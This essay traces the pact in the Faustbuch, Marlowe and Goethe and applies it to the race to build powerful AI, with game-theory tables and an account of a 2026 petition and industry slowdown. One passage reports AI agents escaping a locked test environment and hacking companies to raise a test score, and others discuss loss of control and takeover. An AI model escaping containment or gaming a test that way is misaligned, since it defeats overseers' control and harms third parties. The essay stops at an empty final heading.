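# The Faustian bargain as a frame for building powerful AI

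## The pact in the Faustbuch, Marlowe and Goethe

A Faustian bargain is a deal in which someone gives up something of the highest value for knowledge, power or gain. The name comes from Faust, a scholar of German legend who trades his soul to a devil. Commentators now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), usually to describe companies and governments that hurry to build very powerful systems without knowing what they will have to give up.

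The terms of Faust's bargain vary between versions, so it matters which one a writer has in mind. In the Faustbuch, an anonymous German book of 1587, and in Christopher Marlowe's English tragedy of about 1592, Faust makes a pact to sell his soul for a fixed term of the devil's service, and the devil takes it when the term ends. Johann Wolfgang von Goethe's *Faust*, published in two parts in 1808 and 1832, replaces the pact with a wager that Faust loses only if he meets a certain condition. The devil who serves him is Mephistopheles, though each author spells the name differently.

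### The Faustbuch

The legend grew up around a real person, Georg Faust, an astrologer and fortune-teller who died about 1540 and whom later writers called Johann. Baron (2009) notes in *Georg Faustus* that few reliable sources on his life exist. The records that Rose (1925) gathers in *The history of the damnable life and deserved death* are mostly hostile. An abbot called Faust a vagabond and a knave in 1507, and the town council of Ingolstadt expelled him in 1528.

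Johann Spies, a Frankfurt printer, published the Faustbuch in the autumn of 1587, and at least four reprints followed before the end of the year. The earliest surviving English translation, signed "P. F.", dates from 1592. In the story, Faust is a poor farmer's son who becomes a doctor of divinity at Wittenberg, tires of the scriptures and takes up magic. He wants "to know the secrets of heaven and earth", and one night he goes to a crossroads in a wood and conjures Mephistopheles.

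The bargaining takes three meetings. At the first, Faust makes three demands: the spirit must obey him until he dies, bring him whatever he asks for, and tell him nothing but the truth. Mephistopheles replies that he cannot agree without leave from Lucifer, his prince, and that devils give nothing to anyone who does not promise to be theirs. Faust says he will have his request and still not be damned. (In the German he is terrified at this point. The English translator misread the phrase and merely has him stand up.)

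Mephistopheles comes back that evening with authority to deal, and Faust presents a new list. He now asks to become a spirit himself, "in shape and quality". Mephistopheles is to be his servant, fetch him anything, stay in the house unseen by others, and appear on command in any form. The demand for true answers has dropped out. Mephistopheles accepts all of it, on five conditions of his own:

1. Faust gives himself to Lucifer, body and soul.
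2. He confirms the gift in writing, in his own blood.
3. He becomes an enemy to all Christian people.
4. He denies his Christian belief.
5. He lets nobody change his mind.

The fifth condition shuts out the advice that might have led Faust to break the other four.

Faust agrees that after twenty-four years of service the devils may carry him off, "body, soul, flesh, blood, or goods". He has heard these terms but does not fully grasp them. He thinks the devil "not so black as they used to paint him", and hell not so hot as people say. When he pricks a vein in his left hand, the words *O homo fuge* ("O man, flee") appear there as if in blood, and he writes the deed anyway. He explains that his own gifts have not brought him the learning he wants and that no living man can teach him more.

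Faust questions Mephistopheles closely about hell only after signing the pact. Mephistopheles describes at length endless burning and freezing, with no hope of release. He also admits that the devils had begun to influence Faust before he ever conjured. They saw that Faust despised his degree in divinity, and they planted the idea that he would never get what he wanted without a devil's help.

Mephistopheles serves Faust well, up to a point. He steals wine from the cellars of dukes and fine clothes from merchants, teaches Faust to write almanacs that always come true, and flies him round the world. But when Faust wants to marry, a ring of fire nearly burns him to death, because marriage is God's institution and he has sworn to defy God. When Faust asks how God made the world, Mephistopheles threatens to tear him into thousands of pieces, and vanishes. Moments earlier, Mephistopheles had mentioned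 that he was not bound to do anything that would hurt hell's kingdom, an exception that appears nowhere in the articles.

After seventeen years an old neighbour begs Faust to repent, and he nearly does. Mephistopheles twists his head, tells him it is too late and demands a second deed in blood for the remaining seven years, which Faust signs. It may not have been too late. Rose calls the pact irrevocable, but the narrator remarks quite early that sinners regain God's favour through true repentance, and that Faust might have remembered this. According to the narrator, Faust stays bound because he is convinced that his sins are greater than God can forgive. In an edition of 1589, Faust gives a different reason. When a Franciscan friar tries to convert him, he answers that the devil has kept his side of the bargain and it would be dishonourable not to do the same.

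On his last night, Faustus gives his student friends supper in a village near Wittenberg, confesses everything, and asks them to stay in bed whatever they hear. Between midnight and one o'clock a storm shakes the house. In the morning the students find blood all over the hall, his brains on the wall, and his body outside on the horse dung.

Spies sold the book as a warning and addressed it on the title page to "presumptuous, inquisitive and godless Persons", so curiosity is one of the sins it condemns. Rose thinks the target was anyone who used science, which at the time included magic, to look for answers beyond the Church's teaching. He also thinks the author wrote as a Lutheran, and the ending is good evidence for this. Nobody saves Faust, whereas in the older Catholic legend of Theophilus of Adana, who also made a covenant with the devil, the Virgin Mary saves the sinner. Rose did not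 believe the German scholar Eugen Wolff, who argued in 1912 that the book was really a Catholic parody of Luther and had to explain away its jokes about the Pope as later insertions.

### Marlowe's Doctor Faustus

Marlowe's *The Tragical History of Doctor Faustus* kept the pact signed in blood, its twenty-four-year term and most of the Faustbuch's plot. The play survives in two versions, printed in 1604 and 1616. The second is longer and has more comic scenes. The 1604 text opens with Faustus (Marlowe uses the Latin form of the name) in his study. He rejects logic because it only teaches him to argue, which he can already do, medicine because it can't raise the dead, and law because he thinks it is for drudges. He then reads in the Bible that the reward of sin is death and rejects divinity too, without reading the rest of the verse, from Paul's letter to the Romans, which promises eternal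 life as God's gift.

Marlowe's Faustus wants knowledge, including "strange philosophy" and the secrets of foreign kings, but he wants power much more. He plans to have spirits bring him gold from India, wall all Germany with brass, dress the students in silk and invent new engines of war. He also plans to drive out the Prince of Parma, who commanded the Spanish army in the Netherlands, and reign in his place.

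Mephistopheles is surprisingly candid with Faustus. He says he came because devils fly to anyone they hear cursing God, hoping to get that person's soul, and not because the spells compelled him. Faustus asks how a damned spirit can be out of hell. "Why, this is hell, nor am I out of it", Mephistopheles answers. He has seen the face of God and lost it, so he is in torment wherever he goes, and he begs Faustus to stop these "frivolous demands". Faustus tells him to learn some manly fortitude. Then, before any devil has asked for it, Faustus offers his soul in return for twenty-four years of pleasure with Mephistopheles at his command.

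Marlowe's Faustus cannot claim ignorance, because Mephistopheles, who is already suffering damnation, tells him about it before he signs. Faustus does not believe him. Even after signing, he calls hell a fable, and Mephistopheles offers himself as proof that it is real.

In Marlowe's play, Faustus writes the deed in his own blood, which congeals halfway through the sentence that gives away his soul. Mephistopheles fetches hot coals to make it flow again. The words *Homo, fuge* ("Man, flee") appear on Faustus's arm. The finished deed has five conditions, close to those of the Faustbuch. Faustus becomes a spirit "in form and substance", and Mephistopheles serves him, brings him whatever he desires, stays invisible in his house, and appears in whatever shape he pleases. In return, Lucifer may take Faustus, body and soul, after twenty-four years.

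When Faustus first sent his offer to Lucifer, he also asked for an answer to every question. The written deed has no such clause, and when he later asks who made the world, Mephistopheles replies, "I will not". Faustus protests that he has bound him to tell him anything, and Mephistopheles says this covers only what is "not against our kingdom". Mephistopheles does answer questions about the motions of the planets, but Faustus complains that the answers are freshmen's stuff and that his own servant could have told him as much.

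Faustus also does little with the power. He never builds the brass wall. While invisible in Rome, he snatches dishes from the Pope's table and boxes his ear. At the Emperor's court he calls up spirits who look like Alexander the Great and his mistress, and puts horns on the head of a knight who sneered at him. He sells a horse-dealer a horse that turns into hay in the middle of a pond, then cheats him again when he comes back to complain, taking eighty dollars in all. He gets grapes in January for a pregnant duchess. He had meant to be emperor of the world, but by this stage he is living as a court entertainer and thanking dukes for their rewards.

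Marlowe gives Faustus repeated chances to repent, and something different stops him each time. When he sees the writing on his arm, he thinks God would only throw him down to hell. Later he looks at the sky and resolves to give up magic. A Good Angel says God will still pity him, but an Evil Angel says God cannot, because the first condition of the deed made Faustus a spirit. He finds his heart too hard to repent, and admits he would have killed himself long ago if pleasure had not overcome his despair. After the quarrel over the creation, he calls on Christ. Lucifer arrives, accuses him of breaking his promise and puts on a parade of the Seven Deadly Sins, which delights Faustus. Near the end, an Old Man urges him to ask for mercy. Mephistopheles threatens to tear his flesh, and Faustus confirms the deed in blood a second time and asks for Helen of Troy as his lover. In his last hour he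 begs time to stand still and offers to burn his books, but the devils take him at midnight.

Critics have long argued over whether Marlowe meant Faustus to have a real choice or wrote him as a man whom God had already rejected. The two printed versions differ on this point. In the 1604 version the Good Angel tells him that it is never too late "if Faustus can repent", while the 1616 version has "will" instead of "can".

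### Goethe's Faust

In both tellings, wanting to know too much leads a man to hell. The German playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing found that hard to accept, and Rose credits him with changing the story. In the fragments of his Faust play, Faust's only motive is a thirst for knowledge, and he is saved. Goethe, who first saw the legend as a puppet show, worked on his own version for most of his life.

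Goethe's Faust contains two bets. The first comes in a prologue set in heaven, where Mephistopheles bets the Lord that he can lead Faust astray, and the Lord lets him try for as long as Faust lives. The Lord expects mistakes, since people err for as long as they strive, but he trusts that a good man keeps some instinct for the right way. Faust doesn't know about this bet.

Faust makes his own wager later, in his study. He has been through every branch of learning and feels no wiser, and he doubts that a devil can offer anything that would satisfy him. So he agrees that he may die on the day he stretches out contented on an idler's bed, or lets pleasure fool him into being pleased with himself. Mephistopheles may have him if he ever says to a passing moment, "Ah, still delay—thou art so fair!" (in Bayard Taylor's translation).

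In Goethe's version, Faust still signs in blood, but the wager has no fixed term. The pact in the Faustbuch and Marlowe falls due on a known date, whatever Faust does in the meantime. Under Goethe's wager, he could in principle live out his life and keep his soul, provided he is never content enough to stop wanting more.

Other people suffer the consequences of the pact long before Faust does. In Part One of Goethe's *Faust*, he seduces a young woman, Gretchen. A sleeping draught he supplies kills her mother, he kills her brother in a street fight, and Gretchen drowns their baby and faces execution for it.

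In the last act of Goethe's *Faust Part II* (in A. S. Kline's 2003 translation), Faust is extremely old and rules a stretch of coast that the Emperor granted him. His labourers have reclaimed the land from the sea with dikes and canals. Baucis, an old woman who lives on the dunes, watched the work and distrusts it. The men dug by day to no effect, but at night she saw fires moving about and heard cries of pain, and in the morning there was a dam or a canal. Mephistopheles, who runs Faust's shipping, went out with two ships and has come home with twenty. He says that war, trade and piracy cannot be separated.

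Baucis and her husband Philemon own a hut, some lime trees and a chapel, on the only land in view that does not belong to Faust. The sound of the chapel bell torments him. He has offered them a holding on the new land, but Baucis does not trust ground that was recently under water. Faust tells Mephistopheles to go and push them aside. Mephistopheles takes three armed men and breaks down the door, and the old couple die of terror. A traveller staying with them fights back and dies too, and scattered coals set the hut on fire. Watching the blaze from his balcony, Faust plans a watchtower for the site. A minute later he says, "I wanted them moved, not dead", and curses the men who did it.

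Faust had given different instructions, and the introduction to one English edition, *Goethe's Faust*, holds that these deaths therefore involve no tragic conflict in his mind. But he gave those instructions to a devil, Mephistopheles, who had told him in advance to expect "a little force", and they concerned people who had already refused to leave. Goethe also has Mephistopheles turn to the audience and mention Naboth's vineyard, the biblical story of a man who dies because a king covets his land.

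That night a grey woman called Care slips through the keyhole and breathes on Faust, and he goes blind. Blindness makes him hurry to finish the work. He calls out his labourers, hears the clatter of shovels and rejoices at the progress. The sound comes from spirits of the dead, whom Mephistopheles has summoned to dig Faust's grave. Faust orders Mephistopheles, his overseer, to bring in more men by paying, enticing or forcing them. Mephistopheles mutters that the sea will destroy the dikes in the end.

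Faust then describes his unfinished plan to drain a marsh and make room for millions of people, who will live there free but never quite safe, and win their freedom again every day. He says he would dare to tell that moment, "Stay a while! You are so lovely!" He enjoys his highest moment now, in anticipation of that one, and falls dead.

Mephistopheles thinks he has won, and Faust's words alone give him a case. Rose argues that Faust wins the bet because no moment of ecstasy ever absorbs him. Faust's grammar supports this reading, since he says only what he *would* say, to a future he never sees. But he also claims to be savouring the highest moment as he speaks. Goethe's characters never debate who won. Angels come down scattering roses and carry off Faust's soul while Mephistopheles is distracted by lust for the angels, and he complains that he has been swindled.

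The angels say they can rescue whoever goes on striving, and that love from above must meet him. Gretchen, now a penitent in heaven, pleads for him. Rose says that Faust redeems himself by using his power unselfishly for others, which is hard to reconcile with the press-gang and the burnt hut. The angels do not mention what he built, and nobody in the closing scene mentions Philemon and Baucis.

### The terms side by side

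| | Faustbuch (1587) | Marlowe (about 1592) | Goethe (1808, 1832) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Faust seeks | Secrets of heaven and earth; then pleasure | Power, wealth and knowledge | A moment that could satisfy him |
| What he pays | Body and soul, after 24 years | Body and soul, after 24 years | His soul, only if he asks a moment to stay |
| Does he know the price when he signs? | Yes, but he makes light of hell and learns the details later | Yes; Mephistopheles describes hell and he does not believe it | He knows the stake and doubts he can lose it; the terms leave out what others will pay |
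| Who else suffers | Victims of thefts and tricks; a devil attacks the old neighbour, without success | The knight, the horse-dealer, the Pope's friars, the Old Man | Gretchen and her family; Philemon, Baucis and their guest; the labourers |
| Is there a way out? | Repentance, according to the narrator; Faust despairs of it | Repentance, according to the Good Angel; critics dispute whether he is capable of it | Yes: never to be content; in the event, heaven intervenes |
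| How it ends | The devil kills him | Devils carry him to hell | Angels carry his soul to heaven |

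## The pact as a warning against racing to build powerful AI

Faust always knows that he is making a deal, but Klowden and Tao (2026) argue in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that people have made one with AI without deciding to. Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, both use AI tools in their daily research. They write that we have already adopted a Faustian bargain "de facto", by giving these tools more and more access to our data, ways of working and decisions in return for the promise of doing more kinds of task, faster and with less drudgery.

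They blame competition. A company that stops to weigh the economic, social and moral costs of a tool may lose ground to one that simply adopts it, so everyone adopts in a hurry. Klowden and Tao call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if none defected. The hurry also crowded out a more basic question, which is why anyone should build the technology at all. Stem cell research moved slowly enough for people to argue about its ethics before it spread, but AI did not. While the two were writing their paper in ordinary software, at least three AI agents inserted themselves into the draft uninvited. (They took the additions out.)

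Klowden and Tao still want people to keep developing and using AI, with human needs at the centre. They think strict regulation at this stage would mostly shut down the good uses, such as scientific research, and leave many wasteful and malicious ones running. Someone can call a technology a Faustian bargain and still accept it, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg did with nuclear power.

Ed Simon, who teaches humanities at Carnegie Mellon University, is gloomier. In *Devil's Contract* (2024), his history of the Faust story, he calls the present age the "Faustocene". *Why the Faustian Bargain Has Captivated Our Minds*, his summary of the book, lists ChatGPT and deepfakes alongside wildfires as products of the same hubris, a desire for power disguised as a thirst for knowledge. He finds the legend modern because it centres on a written contract, and he compares Faust's signature to clicking on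 a phone company's agreement. He also stresses how much of what Faustus gets is fake. In Marlowe's play, the Helen of Troy he asks for is a devil made up to look like her. But Simon is criticising a whole civilisation, with AI as one example among several, so he says little about the harm AI in particular does.

An essay on Goethe in the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, is more specific about what people give up. The news site Huxiu republished it as *AI时代的浮士德及其另类悲剧* (2026), roughly "Faust in the age of AI and his alternative tragedy". The essay defines the soul, for the age of AI, as creativity that no algorithm can produce, and argues that people now hand it over gradually. They trade attention for a stream of information and private data for convenience. They let algorithms choose for them, and they leave learning and thinking to systems that generate text. Extreme convenience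 and constant care are enough to make them do this, without any great temptation. In the end, people may give up thinking because they find it too tiring.

The essayist worries most about comfort, a worry that fits Goethe's wager better than the older pact. But the essayist argues from literature rather than from measurements of how much thinking people have given up.

### Loss of control and loss of judgement

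People who call AI a Faustian bargain may have either of two losses in mind, and they often shift between them. One is that people suddenly lose control of AI systems, which act against those who built them and can't be stopped. The other is that people gradually surrender their judgement to systems that do what their users ask.

Evidence that people could lose control of AI grew considerably in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned with what people want, could have been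 catastrophic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though this is a personal estimate that can't be checked against past cases.

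Mathematics shows more clearly how people might surrender judgement. Experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by what Klowden and Tao call its smell, the impression it gives before they check the steps. This works on human proofs because people with poor intuition usually make visible mistakes, but it works badly on AI proofs, which can look flawless and still contain a blunder that a student would have learned to avoid. A proof-checking program can confirm that every step is valid, but a valid proof need not show anyone why the theorem is true. When Klowden and Tao wrote in March 2026, they thought deep conjectures were still out of reach for an AI working alone. By September, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

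Losing control of AI and surrendering our judgement to it are dangers that call for different remedies. An AI that obeyed perfectly would remove the first but might speed up the second, since people would have even less reason to check its work. A pause in building new models would give researchers time to work on alignment, but people could go on handing decisions to the models they already have. The *Economic Observer* essayist imagines a system that predicts and prevents every human error. In the essayist's reading, Mephistopheles fails to destroy Faust because Faust can still make mistakes, and losing this ability would be a deeper crisis than losing control of AI.

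In AI research, giving up judgement could lead to losing control. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude, its AI model, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Alex Cloud, a researcher there, wrote in July that he was still writing his own code a year earlier. Now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. Cloud expects the trend to continue, possibly until AI development needs almost no human input. If it does, researchers would hand over their judgement one task at a time, and might no longer understand the systems well enough to step in when needed.

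### The bargain and the summoned demon

Elon Musk used a different piece of devil lore in October 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He described a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon but is wrong. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* used the same image in March 2023, crediting it to his colleague Ross Douthat. Klein wrote that the coders were casting spells with no idea what would come through the portal.

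Musk's image is easy to confuse with the Faust story because Faust also conjures a devil. Musk's magician is ruined because the demon escapes, so a stronger pentagram would have saved him. It would not have helped Faust, who in the Faustbuch and in Marlowe is ruined when the deal's term ends and the devil takes what Faust promised him.

Summoning is therefore a better image than the bargain for the fear of losing control, though the bargain suits the surrender of judgement. The bargain can also cover loss of control, but only when the builders know the danger and accept it for what they hope to gain. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

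### The race as a game

A small game shows how two developers could both accept such a gamble and race, even if both would prefer not to. Suppose A and B each choose between pausing and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

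If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A gets one more point by racing either way, so A races, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both pausing. Trust doesn't help, because A gains by racing even if A is certain that B will pause.

The value of 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner survives to benefit. An unsafe AI could harm its maker as much as anyone else, so suppose the lone racer expects only 2.

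| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too (3 against 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both pause and one where both race, so A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B pauses, A can expect 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. Pausing is better when *p* is more than one half.

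Suppose a lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, and the catastrophe counts as −16. The racer's expected payoff then drops from 4 to 4(1 − *q*) − 16*q*, or 4 − 20*q*. Once *q* passes 5%, this is less than the 3 each side gets if both pause, so each does best to pause if the other does. At 10%, the expected payoff is 2. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than −16 would reach the same conclusion at a much smaller risk.

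But a catastrophe wouldn't spare the developer that had paused. If everyone faces the 10% risk whenever anyone races, the lone pauser's payoff falls from 0 to −1.6, and the payoff to each of two racers falls from 1 to −0.7. Two racers now both expect a loss, yet racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, because pausing alone forfeits the gains and leaves the danger in place. With these numbers, A should pause alone only if joining the race would raise the risk from 10% to more than about 15%. Companies that think careful builders should lead the field believe that their joining lowers the risk.

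The assurance game also needs both sides to believe in the danger. If B still expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, B will race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well.

### What people in the race say about stopping alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition that reads in places like a description of these games. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It leaves open whether anyone should use those tools.

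akrolsmir (2026), in a plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The programmer Willison later gave a total of 1,324. The companies' own accounts endorsed the petition, and Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on it, contrasts this with the call for a pause in 2023, which came from outside the leading companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed the petition the same day and called talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the greater danger. Meta's own chief AI scientist had signed it.

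Seventy signatories added comments, which akrolsmir also copied. Several rule out stopping alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes that "we can't do this unless everyone does". Dylan Moore of OpenAI thinks the United States should not slow down while its competitors advance. These comments fit both versions of the game, because in each, a player who expects the others to race does best by racing too.

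The versions differ on what a company would do if it knew that the others had stopped, and the signatories disagree on this too. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI thinks it is in each company's interest to go as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off otherwise, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Jon Wolverton of Google believes AI could easily do as much damage to its creators as to anyone else, and Micah Carroll of OpenAI fears that no nation will win an international race and "we will all lose together". Both have in mind the lower payoff from racing that makes the situation an assurance game. So, apparently, does Jeff Klingner of Google, who expects coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs can all see that the rest also want to slow down. He would be right in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would keep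 racing despite that knowledge, so they would need an agreement with penalties.

The comments come from people who chose to sign, and most of them don't decide how fast their companies move. The companies' actions are better evidence. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development without waiting for anyone else. So a company can stop alone for a while when the danger comes from its own systems. But by early September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap.

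### From the petition to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

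David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. But continuing to race wouldn't prove that, because in an assurance game a company can sincerely want everyone to pause and still keep racing until it is confident that the others will stop. Karpf (2026) makes a better objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that a commercial race is a recipe for terrible outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself.

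Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because beyond that point Chinese projects that hadn't slowed down would overtake them. A pause within that lead does little harm, so the amount of safety work anyone can do depends heavily on the size of the lead.

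On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, though Amodei still considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

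By early December the companies were still discussing what to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that each lab adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but noted that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models more capable.

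The outcome of an assurance game depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing. An early attempt to look inside a company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave the public only a partial view. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually close access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

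## The case for accepting the bargain

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not to stop, so he would still accept the bargain, but on better terms. Many people who expect a technology to seriously harm them would do the same, and some of them find encouragement in the Faust story.

### Goethe's happy ending

James Poulos writes in Palladium's *The Dostoevskian Moment* (April 2026) that "the Faustian bargain was once a bad deal", and that Goethe made it a good one with a few changes. On this reading, Faust benefits in every way. Mephistopheles helps him master war and nature and make new land where free people can keep striving. Faust dies happy, and his soul goes to heaven better than it was when he staked it.

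Poulos, who writes about technology and religion, thinks today's admirers of Faust have kept this version without dwelling on the angels. They conclude from it that using technology to master the universe is a good deal, and that people can know this before they sign because Mephistopheles keeps his promises. Poulos finds similar logic in *Zero to One*, where the investor Peter Thiel argues that people who expect a definite future can work to shape it, while those who think the future is random give up trying. Anyone with this outlook will distrust a pause because, as Poulos describes it, a man who stops partway begins to lose the mastery he has already gained.

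The ending of Goethe's *Faust* gives the optimists less support than they need. Heaven rescues Faust even though Mephistopheles has a fair claim to have won, and the old couple on the dunes are still dead. If the deal turned out well, it did so only for Faust, and its terms did not provide for his rescue.

Poulos worries instead that the person who made the bargain may no longer exist to enjoy it. He cites Thiel's argument about civilisations that can travel faster than light. Anyone in such a civilisation could launch a devastating weapon, so Thiel argued that its members would have to be either demons, under such total control that nobody could act alone, or angels, with no self-interest at all. Poulos points out that neither case leaves room for the free, self-directed man Faust hoped to become. He sees a milder form of the problem in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who says he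 aims for "zero" introspection, or as little as possible, to keep moving forward.

Andreessen's firm and its allies are betting that people can live alongside the vast powers they create and rise to a higher state. Lejla Johnsen, a partner at the firm, lists "emotional agility" among its big ideas for 2026 and wants tools that help people master themselves. Poulos, an Orthodox Christian, doubts that people can do this without an authority above the self, which he finds in Christ. But his objection doesn't depend on his faith, because if a deal changes what people want, their being pleased with the result is poor evidence that they were right to make it.

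### Weinberg's nuclear bargain

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who helped design the first large reactors and ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973, first called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain at a scientific meeting in Philadelphia in 1971. He published the talk in *Science* the following year. In a 1979 article, *Nuclear Energy*, he wrote, "I have often said that Goethe's Faust was redeemed", and he took this as a sign that people would eventually master nuclear technology.

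Weinberg (1996), in *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy—II*, restated the terms of the bargain. Nuclear engineers offered society the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns and so could supply almost unlimited energy. Even their ordinary reactors produced cheaper energy than fossil fuels, with very little pollution. In return, society had to watch over the technology constantly, through institutions that would last far longer than any it was used to. In a November 1972 speech, quoted in the blog post *Weinberg on Nuclear Safety* (2016), he said that waste containing plutonium would stay potentially dangerous for 200,000 years.

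Weinberg's *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* sets out what keeping watch would involve. A thousand American reactors would stand on about a hundred isolated sites, which would cover 5,000 square miles, including the waste stores. Some 200,000 people would work there under the kind of security the government had imposed during the war. The operators would need the professional standing of airline pilots, and the organisations employing them would have to survive for as long as the reactors stayed radioactive, because nobody can simply abandon a nuclear plant. Weinberg admitted that this meant giving up freedom for the sake of order, but he hoped to confine the loss to those sites.

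Alvin Weinberg thought nuclear energy was worth the long-term care it required because doing without it would also cause harm. Coal killed miners and damaged the lungs of people living downwind, and burning it added carbon dioxide to the air. By 1979 he was warning that atmospheric carbon dioxide could double by about 2050, an unprecedented experiment with the climate. He wanted to push solar power as hard as possible but expected it to remain intermittent and expensive, and he would not count on fusion. He believed that losing nuclear energy would burden later generations more than looking after it would.

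Weinberg worried more about accidents than about waste. He used an estimate that each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a serious release of radioactivity. With 100 reactors, that meant one accident every 200 years. With 10,000 reactors, enough to make nuclear power the world's main source of energy, it meant one every two years, and he didn't think the public would accept that. Reactors therefore had to become safer as their number grew.

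Weinberg's opponents answered that people are imperfect and that whatever can go wrong will. He replied that people are also ingenious. Human error had caused or worsened the two worst accidents at American power reactors, at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Three Mile Island in 1979, but both times the operators improvised, contained the damage and kept radiation from harming anyone. These two narrow escapes are weak evidence for either side of the argument.

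A nuclear advocate whose father did safety research at Oak Ridge later objected on the blog *Weinberg on Nuclear Safety* that Weinberg's own laboratory had found a way out of the bargain without his realising it. Oak Ridge had built a molten-salt reactor, in which the fuel is part of a hot liquid. Operators could process the fuel on site while the reactor runs, and put plutonium and other long-lived elements back in to burn. The remaining waste would stop being dangerous after about 300 years. Processing on site would also eliminate most shipments of spent fuel, which Weinberg had expected to reach at least 7,000 a year by 2000 if breeders spread as planned.

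The blogger is making a case for a favourite technology, and the engineers he quotes said that burning the long-lived waste needed further study. Society would still have to keep watch for three hundred years, a far shorter time but longer than the United States has existed. Weinberg had long championed liquid fuel himself, and after Three Mile Island he asked whether engineers had the nerve to start again with a design less prone to melting down. The pressurised-water reactor, the common American type, began as a reactor small enough to fit in a submarine. In *Preface*, a tribute to Weinberg, his Oak Ridge colleague Spiewak records that the liquid-metal breeder won out and work on liquid fuels stopped.

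The benefits also depended on engineering. In 1972 Weinberg's colleagues thought breeders could compete with ordinary reactors once uranium reached about $75 a kilogram. By 1991 reactors had become so expensive to build that the figure was over $500, while uranium sold for about $15. Weinberg concluded that the expense had tarnished the dream of limitless energy, though he still hoped molten-salt breeders might be cheaper.

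Faust has to accept Lucifer's terms, but engineers can change a technology's drawbacks and benefits, so a society can look for better terms before deciding whether to accept it. Alignment research attempts this for AI by seeking to gain its abilities without losing control of them. But the history of the molten-salt reactor suggests that a promising design also needs funding for its development, preferably before the industry settles on another.

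### Careful builders at the front

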